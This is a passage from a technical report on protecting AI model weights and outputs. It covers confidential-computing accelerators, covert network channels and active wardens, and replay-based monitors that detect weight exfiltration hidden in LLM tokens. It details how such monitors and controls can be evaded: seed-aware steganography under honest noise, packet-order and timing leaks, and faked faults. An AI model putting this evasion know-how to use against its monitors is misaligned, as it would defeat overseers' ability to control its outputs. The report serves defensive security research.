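This makes Nvidia's system hard to use for destination control. The customer's software on the CPU can read the output and send it over the network. Either a supervisor in the accelerator's firmware would have to encrypt the output for its final recipient before the CPU got it, or a second supervisor would have to control the CPU's connections.

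Researchers at Huawei have shown that an accelerator can protect its data without a trusted host, even if it wasn't designed to. They proposed a design called Ascend-CC in 2024. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues tested its successor, GuardAIn, on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator, changing the firmware and software but not the hardware (*GUARDAIN*).

The host copies an encrypted model and an encrypted prompt into the accelerator's memory and signals the accelerator to start. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory, checks the list of operations, and only then decrypts the model and the prompt. It encrypts the answer with the user's key and lets the host collect it.

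The accelerator checks the list of operations because the host writes it. A malicious host could add an instruction to copy some of the weights into the space for the answer. The accelerator would then encrypt the weights and send them to the user, who might be working with the host. To prevent this, the model's developer creates an authentication tag for the correct sequence of programs, and the user creates another for their locations in memory. The accelerator recalculates both tags and stops if either differs.

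GuardAIn always encrypts the output for the user, whatever the model's code does. If the developer hid an instruction that copied the user's medical records into the answer, only the user could read them. This is a simple form of destination control, but it doesn't control what goes into the answer. A mistake in the model's code could still copy weights there, a case that Dhar and colleagues leave out of scope.

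The protection also fails if several users share one accelerator, because a dishonest developer could copy one user's data into the answer sent to an accomplice. GuardAIn therefore allows only one user at a time. Supporting more would require labeling memory and tracking data as it moves between users. A supervisor would need similar labels to stop data from being relayed through approved channels.

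Google and Amazon also offer some protection. Google mentions TPU enclaves in its design for private AI services, according to Gloria Z. Amazon's Nitro system isolates customers' virtual machines and prevents Amazon staff from accessing them, a claim an outside reviewer has checked. Amazon's Trainium accelerators run in servers built on Nitro, so their protection seems to come mainly from the surrounding system.

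Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with their own enclaves from those that rely on the host for isolation. They say host isolation is not fully secure, partly because data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator. It also depends heavily on the cloud company. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about a rogue administrator, but a regulator could not rely on Amazon's Nitro system to enforce a rule against Amazon.

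### Protecting more than one accelerator

A large model needs many accelerators, so protecting only the connection to the host leaves most of the traffic exposed. The H100 does not encrypt NVLink, so customers who use several H100s together for confidential computing have to trust the connections between them. Nvidia says that Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the CPUs, the accelerators and the links between them.

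A rack of 72 accelerators would be enough to run many large models without sending readable data over a cable. But encrypted NVLink doesn't by itself limit which accelerators may communicate, because the customer's software selects which of the available accelerators work together. Destination control would require a supervisor or an outside authority to approve the group before its members exchanged keys.

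ITX could support this in theory, but the prototype worked with only one IPU and didn't encrypt links to other IPUs. Vaswani and colleagues say a later version could add encryption circuits to those links.

GuardAIn would have more difficulty because it encrypts data on four ordinary processor cores inside the accelerator. Together, the cores encrypt at most 6.1 GB per second, and about 1.6 GB per second with large blocks of data. The links between Ascend 910A accelerators carry 60 GB per second, roughly ten times the higher speed and almost 40 times the lower. Dhar and colleagues conclude that protecting these links would require dedicated encryption hardware.

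So the designs that don't trust the host have worked only on single accelerators, and Nvidia's protection for larger groups relies on the host CPUs. Being limited to one accelerator is a serious problem for GuardAIn in particular, because a single Ascend 910A doesn't have enough memory to run a model with 13 billion parameters on prompts longer than about 2,000 tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is about 30 times as big.

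### Measured slowdowns

The table compares each protected accelerator with the same accelerator running without protection. The slowdown is the extra time as a percentage of the unprotected time.

| System | Workload | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITX (Vaswani and colleagues) | Training, 32 passes through the data | ResNet-20 | 58% |
| ITX | Training, 32 passes | ResNet-56 | about 14% |
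| ITX | Training, 64 passes | ResNet-110 | 3% |
| GuardAIn (Dhar and colleagues) | Answering a 50-token prompt | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 16% |
| GuardAIn | Answering a 2,000-token prompt | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.9% |
| GuardAIn | Answering a 2,000-token prompt | Llama3-ChatQA-1.5, 8 billion parameters | 0.03% |
| GuardAIn | Training | NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | 0.16% |

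The extra time was similar in all three ITX results, although the results look very different. The networks learned to classify 50,000 small images. From the reported speeds, ResNet-20 took about 58 seconds without protection and 92 seconds with it, while ResNet-110 took about 1,089 seconds without protection and 1,123 with it. Protection therefore added about 34 seconds to each of these jobs and about 26 seconds to ResNet-56.

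Nearly all of this time went into setting up the protected job and shutting it down, and encrypting data during the job accounted for only 4% of the overhead. Vaswani and colleagues summarise the overhead as less than 5%, which is true only of the longest job in their test. However, a fixed delay of half a minute would hardly matter in a run lasting weeks. Even if a large run restarted nine times a day, it would lose less than five minutes a day, or about 0.3%. A larger accelerator might take longer to set up because it has more memory to wipe.

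GuardAIn's relative overhead also falls as the job gets bigger. Encryption time grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but Dhar and colleagues found that processing time grows faster. A larger model also does much more arithmetic for each token, while the amount of text to encrypt stays the same. This doesn't apply to loading a model, because the accelerator has to decrypt all of it. For GPT-Neo, decryption added about 0.17 seconds, increasing loading time by 50 to 71%. A chatbot loads its model once and then answers many questions, so its users would rarely notice the delay.

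These results show that protecting the connection between a host and an accelerator can add little overhead. Neither test used more than one accelerator, so the results don't show whether the same is true of encrypting the much faster links between accelerators. The ResNet models are also tiny by current standards, with fewer than two million parameters each. Nvidia advertises nearly the same throughput on Blackwell with confidential computing on or off, but that is a manufacturer's claim. The ITX and GuardAIn figures also come from the systems' designers, who do describe their tests in detail.

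### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The SL5 Standard sets out what accelerators would need to resist the most capable state attackers. SL5 is the highest of five security levels in a 2024 RAND report. Thiergart and colleagues published the standard's first draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

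The draft would require several features that a flexHEG supervisor also needs:

- Each accelerator has its own secret identity key and can attest to its firmware.
- Accelerators check each other's identity before they exchange data, without relying on the host.
- The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and the host can't override it.
- The accelerator encrypts all traffic to other accelerators.
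- The accelerator runs only signed code, including the small programs that do the arithmetic.
- Tamper protection covers the processing cores and the memory, as well as the part that stores the keys.

The accelerator must also block the host's access before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting its output before it restores that access. GuardAIn already works this way. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer would test a sample of the accelerators to check that these features work.

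Signed code doesn't completely solve the problem, because an attacker may be able to combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence. One approved operation might copy data within the memory and another might send a block of memory to the host. Normal work requires both, but an attacker could use them together to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues write that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

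They suggest two solutions. Firmware could check the order of operations, as Ascend-CC does, but this requires help from the accelerator's manufacturer. Alternatively, a company could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. The company could do this without the manufacturer, but its software might become more complicated.

The draft calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. Anything too large for this connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. Each part that holds weights must be inside a single facility, and no network may connect two of them directly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

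The draft is meant to protect an AI company's secrets, so the company approves the code and the destinations, and a regulator has no way to refuse them. Still, most of the hardware would be the same if a regulator could refuse, and companies that want to protect their weights have a commercial reason to pay for it. FlexHEG would mainly need to add a requirement for outside signatures and a way to stop the owner from switching the protection off.

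Companies would need to ask for these features early. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security takes years to develop and that buyers have to influence manufacturers while a chip is still being planned.

### Forged attestations

All these systems depend on attestation, and in 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to some current servers could defeat it by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between a processor and its memory. In some of the attacks, the researchers extracted the secret keys that the processor uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear to be a genuine enclave running approved code.

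This would make the key service a weak point in destination control. The service does not inspect the machine directly, so it would accept the false attestation and send the decryption key. The attacker could then decrypt the data on any computer they chose. A thief might need to break into only one machine to steal the weights, however secure the other enclaves were.

An owner trying to use thousands of accelerators to evade a rule would probably need more than one stolen identity. The key service could limit each identity to one job at a time and flag any processor that appeared in two places. Manufacturers can also revoke a stolen key once they learn of the theft, but that would not protect data the key had already unlocked.

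Nvidia's accelerators are affected indirectly, because their protection relies on the CPU's enclave. If the CPU's attestation is false, a customer can't be sure what software is controlling the accelerator, even if the accelerator's own attestation is genuine.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. Nvidia's documents exclude physical attacks too, according to Thiergart and colleagues. This is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly need protection from hackers and dishonest administrators and can rely on the cloud company to guard its buildings. It is much less reasonable when the building's owner is suspected of cheating. Gloria Z considers some of these attacks relatively easy for a state trying to evade a treaty.

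A secure enclosure around the whole server could make the memory connection much harder to reach, but it would not protect against the manufacturer, which certifies the identity keys. Anyone who controls certification can create a valid identity for a machine that doesn't exist. This is true even in ITX, where each security chip generates a secret that the manufacturer never learns, because the manufacturer still issues the certificates.

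Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't inspect the hardware. Open designs for security chips exist, including OpenTitan, and some have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks, but even with an open design, outsiders can't verify that nobody kept a copy of the keys.

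## How can data leak through the packets and timing of an approved channel?

A program allowed to send encrypted data to only one approved receiver can still choose the timing, length and order of its packets. If it uses these choices to send a message to an observer, it has a covert channel.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The confinement problem is how to make sure the program doesn't pass the data to anyone else. Lampson noted that a customer can see when a program gives wrong answers, but usually gets no sign that it has leaked data.

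Some of his examples are obvious, such as a program that saves the data in a file its author can open. Less obviously, the program can hide information in the amount of the customer's bill if the author receives a copy. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program on the same machine can detect as changes in speed.

Engineers now generally divide covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, the sender changes a value that the receiver can read, such as a field in a packet's header. In a timing channel, the sender conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens, as Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Lampson used "covert channel" more narrowly, for effects such as the load on the machine, and treated storage separately.

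He thought complete isolation would be impractical, and suggested letting the customer determine everything that outsiders can observe about the program. The system would enforce the customer's choices, slowing the program down if necessary. Because enforcement could take a lot of resources, he also suggested a less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

### Counting the choices

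The capacity of a covert channel is the most information it can carry in a given time. A choice among N options that the receiver can tell apart conveys log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so a choice among eight options conveys three bits.

The calculation is slightly harder when some choices take longer than others. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, count the sequences that fit into a given time. Suppose a sender can make each signal take either one or two milliseconds. Three sequences fit exactly into three milliseconds (1+1+1, 1+2 and 2+1), five into four milliseconds and eight into five milliseconds. The number grows by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond, so the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per millisecond (690 bits per second). Allowing longer delays as well would raise the capacity, but never above 1,000 bits per second.

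Random disturbances reduce the channel's capacity but don't remove the channel. Lampson pointed out that with suitable coding, a message will get through reliably as long as the sender has some effect on the system, however slight.

Encryption does little to limit how a program can vary its packets and their timing. In *The Silence of the LANs*, Schulz, Sadeghi and Varadharajan studied IPsec, a standard way to join distant office networks over the internet. A gateway at each site encrypts and authenticates all outgoing traffic. They assumed that the adversary has a program inside one site and an observer on the cable outside, but no keys. A hostile program on a supervised accelerator would be in much the same position as the program inside the site.

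They found that the program could convey more than 18 bits with every packet. Packet size accounts for about 8.4 of those bits, because an encrypted packet can have any of 343 lengths (log<sub>2</sub> 343 ≈ 8.4). Most of the rest come from header fields that the gateway copies from the original packet to the outside of the encrypted one.

Leaking even one bit per packet could matter on an accelerator's links. A network card that sends 24 million packets per second would leak up to 24 megabits per second, enough to copy Llama 3's 810 gigabytes of weights in about three days. This rate is an upper limit, because the observer would have to time packets only 40 nanoseconds apart to reach it.

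Signals can also travel inwards. Someone who controls the cable can delay, reorder or drop packets, and a program inside can detect these changes. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because every packet that arrives is genuine.

### Wardens

A warden is a device that guards a link against covert channels. The name comes from a puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that the prison warden reads. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) distinguishes passive wardens, which watch for suspicious traffic and report it, from active wardens, which change or drop packets.

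A passive warden has to recognise a covert channel before anyone can act, which is difficult because ordinary traffic is also irregular. Li and Song (2026) found in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* that existing detectors are unreliable across different applications and kinds of traffic, and that some raise many false alarms. An active warden can avoid this problem by treating every packet as suspect.

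*NetWarden*, by Xing, Kang and Chen, describes an active warden built on a network switch with 100-gigabit-per-second ports. The warden rewrites headers at essentially full speed, adding 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay. In their tests, an attacker tried to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. Without a defence, some header fields carried 16 bits per packet, so 128 packets would have been enough.

The table gives the main outward channels and the usual remedies.

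| What the sender can vary | Capacity without a defence | Remedy | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields for priority, congestion and fragmentation | 9 bits per packet | Set them to fixed values | Schulz and colleagues |
| Starting sequence number of a connection | 32 bits per connection | Replace it with a random number | Xing and colleagues |
| Port number of a connection | About 15 bits per connection | Replace it with a random number | Cankaya and colleagues |
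| Free memory that the receiver reports | 16 bits per packet | Round it, which leaves 2 bits per packet | Xing and colleagues |
| Packet size | 8.4 bits per packet | Pad, split or combine packets to a standard size | Schulz and colleagues |
| Gap between packets | At least 1 bit per packet | Release packets on a fixed schedule | Schulz and colleagues |

Nobody can be sure such a list is complete. Lampson doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to find every channel, and decades later Schulz and colleagues knew of no systematic method except exhaustive search.

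### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose the Secure Gateway Device, an active warden for a whole data centre. They call the data centre's owner the Prover, because it claims to run only declared work, and the inspector the Verifier. The device is meant to stop the Prover from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, and to stop the Verifier from learning the Prover's secrets.

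It normally sits just inside the gateway that removes internet encryption, so that the Verifier can later check that the outgoing data came from the declared work. A checking facility can run the declared model on the same question and compare the answers. If the answers were still encrypted, the Prover could hide a message in its choice of keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides could generate the keys jointly to prevent this.

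The Prover can keep control of the gateway. Outgoing data reaches the gateway only after passing through the device, so the gateway has no undeclared results to leak.

**Generating random numbers.** The warden needs random numbers to replace those the Prover's computers chose. Fixed replacements would be easier to check, but an attacker who could predict a connection's sequence numbers might be able to hijack the connection. If one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them.

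The two sides therefore generate the random numbers together. Each picks a number and commits to it, for example by publishing its hash. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR. Neither can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. The devices prepare long lists of these results in advance, so packets don't have to wait, and use them in strict order.

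**Rewriting headers.** The warden sets each packet's padding to zero and replaces any header values the sender could choose freely. It must store some of the original values. For instance, if it changes a connection's port number, it must change the number back in every reply, or the reply won't reach the right program. For TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, it must also adjust the sequence numbers in every later packet. Storing this information takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

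In **re-timing**, the warden holds the packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them no longer depend on when the accelerators sent them. This is close to Lampson's idea of letting someone else determine what outsiders can observe. The warden also sends each packet as a fresh light signal, which removes any data hidden in the polarisation or phase of the original light.

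A separate processor computes a hash of the packet's payload, which contains the user's question or the model's answer. It sends only the hash to the Verifier, over a dedicated fibre. The Prover stores the full data in case the Verifier asks about it later.

Each hash should cover a group of packets. If it covered only one token, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin could guess almost any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this. But the groups shouldn't be very large, because checking a hash means repeating all the computation behind it.

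A passive optical splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre between two outputs. Splitters after the warden give the Prover and the Verifier copies of the warden's output, so each can check that the warden used the agreed random numbers. Another splitter lets the Prover check that the line to the Verifier carries only correct hashes.

The hash processor could still signal to the Verifier by varying when it sends each hash. The Prover therefore re-times the hashes with its own device, and the Verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't altered them.

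With this arrangement, the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. NetWarden and flexHEG both rely on one trusted device, which is a serious problem between rival states. A splitter is much simpler than a chip, and it has no software to corrupt. But copying the light only reveals misconduct, so a device in the path still has to stop the traffic. Otherwise, the data may be gone before anyone reacts.

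### What still gets through

Re-timing makes timing channels slower, but the sender can still encode data in the number of packets it puts into each release window. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100-gigabit link, packets of 200 bytes and a window of 10 milliseconds. Up to 625,000 packets fit into each window, so the packet count could convey about 19 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 625,000). With 100 windows per second, that is about 1.9 kilobits per second. Copying 810 gigabytes at that rate would take over a century.

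The order of the packets can leak much more data. Most research on covert channels considers a single connection, but the Prover controls every connection and can choose how to interleave their packets. Even if the packets in a full window were split equally between two connections, the choice among possible orders could convey almost 625,000 bits. That is about 62 megabits per second, enough to copy the same weights in 29 hours.

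To prevent this, the warden would give every connection a fixed number of packets per window and always send the connections in the same order. The Prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the leak substantially but don't give a figure.

A fixed schedule also needs an accurate clock. Schulz and colleagues warn that a burst of traffic can overload a gateway and make it release packets slightly late, which an outside observer might detect. They cite an earlier estimate of 0.16 bits per second for this leak. They designed a correction but say only tests with specialised hardware could confirm that it works.

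The Prover can also leak data by faking faults. If an answer stops partway, the Verifier can't easily tell whether the fault is genuine, and the place where it stops can convey information. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of this leak on the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, or about one per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 failures per day. If each answer could stop after any of 8,000 tokens, each failure would convey up to 13 bits, or about one kilobit per day in total.

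This is tiny, but it could still leak a 256-bit encryption key in about five hours. The estimate also leaves out the choice of which accelerator fails. If an outside observer could identify it, each failure might convey up to 18 more bits, bringing the total to about three kilobits per day. The failure rate is also uncertain because Cankaya and colleagues found no figures for clusters that answer users' questions.

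The Verifier could check the records for unusual failure rates, so a Prover that faked many more failures would attract attention. The warden could also interrupt some answers at random so that the receiver couldn't tell which interruptions were signals, but users would then get more broken answers.

All these estimates leave out messages hidden in the wording of the answers, which the warden passes on unchanged, and signals that leave the building by radio, sound or power line. The warden also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because users can write almost anything in their questions.

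### Checking a sample of the records

The Verifier can't repeat all the data centre's work, so it picks hashes at random and asks the Prover to account for them. The Prover sends the stored questions and answers to a checking facility that both sides accept. The facility repeats the work and recomputes the hashes, without showing the Verifier the data.

As with the random checks of authentication tags, the chance of finding a false record is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is now the fraction of records that are false and k is the number of checks. With 3,200 checks, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching a Prover that falsifies 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so the method remains practical for very large ones.

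But 0.1% of a large data centre's output is a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators could send out up to 40 gigabytes per second, most of it the extra data that accompanies each token. A Prover that replaced one record in a million with stolen data could send out about 3.5 gigabytes per day, so it would need 234 days to send 810 gigabytes. If the Verifier made 3,200 checks per day, it would have about a 53% chance of catching the Prover in that time. Ten times as many checks would raise that chance to over 99.9%.

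The Prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes for each year of records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### No working device yet

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the Secure Gateway Device but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second in Python, a slow programming language. A single 100-gigabit link is roughly 2,600 times as fast.

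They argue that the parts already exist. Stock exchanges record trades with reconfigurable network hardware, and Google has handled 37 gigabits per second of internet traffic in software on an ordinary server. They expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months.

NetWarden has rewritten packet headers at high speed, which is strong evidence that it can be done. Fast re-timing is less certain. Cankaya and colleagues say that re-timing devices have also run at more than 100 gigabits per second, but the part of NetWarden that buffers packets against timing channels reached only 4.5 gigabits per second. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the software that moved packets between the switch and a server, and think a better connection would help. But NetWarden buffers only the connections it flags as suspicious, whereas the Secure Gateway Device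 would have to re-time all traffic.

Nor has anyone attacked the complete design. Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists in network and physical security to try.

### One-way links and the Pump

A data diode is a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. It eliminates any covert channel in the other direction, but the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. Kang and Moskowitz describe a similar arrangement, "blind write-up", and reject it as unreliable for this reason.

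Reliably sending messages from a less secret network to a more secret one requires acknowledgements, and a hostile program on the more secret side can signal to the less secret side by delaying them. If an acknowledgement takes at least one millisecond, this channel can convey up to 1,000 bits per second.

Their solution was the Pump, which the US Naval Research Laboratory later built, according to *The Pump* by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck. The Pump stores each incoming message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay is based on the secret side's recent speed, so the sender doesn't get too far ahead. A program that slows down to signal also slows down later acknowledgements, which makes its next signals take longer.

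Kang and Moskowitz calculated that a buffer with room for n messages reduces the channel's capacity to less than 1/n of what it was. A 100-message buffer would therefore reduce a channel of 1,000 bits per second to less than 10. To support this limit, they considered three ways to exploit the Pump, but for one of them they offered a judgement, not a full proof. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010), in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, later analysed the leak more formally for certain situations.

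The Pump hardly slows legitimate traffic, but it is designed for connections where only acknowledgements need to leave the secret side, and an accelerator has to send out answers. The Pump would suit a connection that only brings data in, such as one that loads training data into a closed cluster. A data diode would suit the line that carries hashes to the Verifier.

### Delay and wasted bandwidth

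The safest way to hide traffic patterns is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, adding dummy packets when there is nothing to send. Schulz and colleagues tested this on an encrypted link between two small networks. The link could carry 201 megabits per second of useful data without the defence, but only 58 to 75 with it.

The link performed much better when the gateway could occasionally adjust the packet size and rate to demand. With an average of one change every ten seconds, the link carried 169 megabits per second of useful data, with an overhead of about 24%. Each change reveals which of 3,750 settings the gateway chose, or about 12 bits, so this version could leak up to 1.2 bits per second. Halving the number of changes halves that maximum. The gateway still made the link less responsive, reducing exchanges per second from 1,462 to 532. *NetShaper*, a newer system, also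 lets its operator choose how much bandwidth to give up and how much delay to accept for more privacy.

For a chatbot, a 10-millisecond delay at the edge of the data centre would hardly matter, because the model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. Wasted bandwidth would be more noticeable. If every connection had to send one packet in every 10-millisecond window, about two-thirds of the packets would be dummies. A 30-millisecond window would avoid most of them. Longer windows also leak less. With a 100-millisecond window, the number of packets could convey only about 230 bits per second, compared with 1,900 with a 10-millisecond window.

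Re-timing would be much harder on the links between accelerators. An H100's NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second is the total for both directions, so the chip can send 4.5 gigabytes in 10 milliseconds. The warden would have to store that data while other accelerators waited for it. A window of 10 microseconds would need a thousandth of the memory and cause far less delay. But with 4 KB packets, the number of packets in each window could then leak about 1 megabit per second from each accelerator, or 810 gigabytes in about 74 days.

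## How can data leak inside a model's legitimate outputs?

A warden can control the size, order and timing of every packet, but it has to pass on the words of the answer, because the customer asked for them. If the software on the accelerator chose those words to carry a hidden message, the approved recipient gets the message too. Hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary is called steganography.

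Language models leave a lot of room for hiding data in their outputs because a question rarely has only one acceptable answer. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. A random number then selects the next token. The same question can therefore get two different good answers, and an outsider who sees one of them can't tell whether it was selected at random or chosen by someone to carry hidden data.

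A model's token probabilities limit how much data a sender can hide in the choice of each token. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, the choice between them can carry one bit. If the chances are 99% and 1%, a sender who picks each token as often as the model would can convey only about 0.08 bits on average. The average for a whole text is its entropy, and no scheme can reliably hide more than that in text with the same statistics as honest output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing schemes come close to this limit.

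Inspecting the text for hidden messages won't solve the problem. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that if basic cryptography works, then for any practical test, some method of hiding messages produces text that the test flags hardly more often than honest text. Simple filters can still catch careless attackers, for example by flagging long strings of numbers or text to which a model assigns low probability.

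Limiting total output helps only up to a point. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain in an online summary of their work that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to slow weight theft. They estimate that inference servers now generate about a terabyte of tokens per day, and the provider can't withhold those without refusing its customers.

### Replaying the answer with the same random numbers

The remaining option is to take away the sender's freedom to choose tokens. Computers usually produce their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Someone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the model should have picked at each position.

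Rinberg and colleagues built a defence on this. They assume that an attacker fully controls the inference server and wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice posing as a customer. The attacker can change any answer before it leaves the server, and the accomplice can write any prompt. In the most cautious version of their analysis, the accomplice also knows the seed. They exclude all other channels, such as timing, which other defences have to block.

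A trusted gateway records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that the attacker can't alter. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and feeds each prompt and its finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. This gives the scores for every position at once and typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating the answer token by token. Checking every answer might therefore take 10 to 33% as much computing as producing them all.

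The tested models add a random number, determined by the seed, to each token's score and select the token with the highest total. The verification server recalculates the totals and compares the top token with the one that the inference server sent. If they differ, it estimates how likely it is that numerical error alone caused the difference. Slightly different hardware could easily have changed the result if the two totals were very close, but probably not if they were far apart.

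This estimate is imperfect. In tests on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible rating, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. It labels a token that fails the first test only "suspicious" if the token was among roughly the eight most likely before the random numbers were added, and "dangerous" otherwise.

The number of tokens that the verification server would accept at each position limits how much data an attacker can leak there. If it would accept only one, the attacker can convey nothing. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and a suspicious token counts as three bits because it is one of eight. The average over all positions is an upper limit on the leak per token, whatever scheme the attacker uses.

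The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the data they could otherwise send. With the checks, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

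The unchecked attacker in this comparison can send any of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, so each token conveys about 17 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 151,936 ≈ 17.2). The output would be gibberish, which even a crude filter would catch. Replay would slow the theft less for an attacker who already had to write natural text. If that text could carry one bit per token, for example, the slowdown would be about 12-fold instead of 200-fold.

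The false-positive rate is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as less than 10<sup>−2</sup> (1%) in their abstract but as 10<sup>−2</sup>% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors were independent, an honest 500-token answer would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time at the lower rate and over 99% of the time at the higher one.

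### Why honest answers differ

Replay is complicated because computers don't always get the same result from the same calculation. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice. Each time, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, so the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

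A language model does billions of such additions for each token. An inference server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its kernels may add numbers in a different order when the batch gets bigger. Changing the accelerators, the kernels or the way the model is divided between accelerators can also change the order. In some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in the batch can affect which experts process a token.

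These differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can determine which one is chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was the same, and that the others usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

They developed the method of scoring tokens alongside Rinberg and colleagues, mainly to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper version of a model. They collected about a million tokens for each of nine configurations of three models. Some configurations ran the model correctly but used different accelerators or software, and others contained deliberate faults. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the genuine model from one whose weights had been compressed to four bits.

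Smaller faults were harder to detect when the hardware didn't match. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on Nvidia's A100 and H200 accelerators differed enough to hide a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. The method detected the same fault when both sides used the same setup. A verification server should therefore match the inference server's hardware and software as closely as possible, because any difference it has to tolerate makes it easier for an attacker to leak data undetected.

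Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method, which compares a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations. It detected the four-bit model after two tokens. However, it can't detect steganography by itself, because an attacker could choose the words first, run the correct model on them and submit genuine internal data.

### Catching a patient attacker

Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the provider to decide how many odd tokens justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm on nearly every honest series. It also missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, because the server used only fairly likely tokens, which counted as suspicious at most, not dangerous. Rinberg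 and colleagues' limit therefore holds only if somebody also monitors the number of suspicious tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose collecting evidence over many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The monitor starts with a score of one, and each answer can raise or lower it depending on whether mismatches are more common than in honest answers. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as the prompts, hardware and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

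The monitor typically needed only 6 to 14 answers to catch an attacker who didn't know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data among the mismatches that honest noise produces. The monitor caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B within 250 answers at 0.026 bits per token, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token, probably because honest mismatches were three times as common on that model.

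The undetected rate is about a third of the upper limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated for the same model, so their limit doesn't seem far too pessimistic. The tested attacks required the accomplice to see the model's probabilities for several candidate tokens, which some commercial services don't supply. Withholding these probabilities would stop the tested attacks but not necessarily slower ones.

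Keeping the seed secret would help more. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. At that rate, an attacker who couldn't search for favourable texts could leak at most about 0.02 bits per token. This defence requires a trusted system to supply the random numbers and make each one depend on the tokens already chosen. The 2% figure comes from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties.

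### A terabyte in under three days

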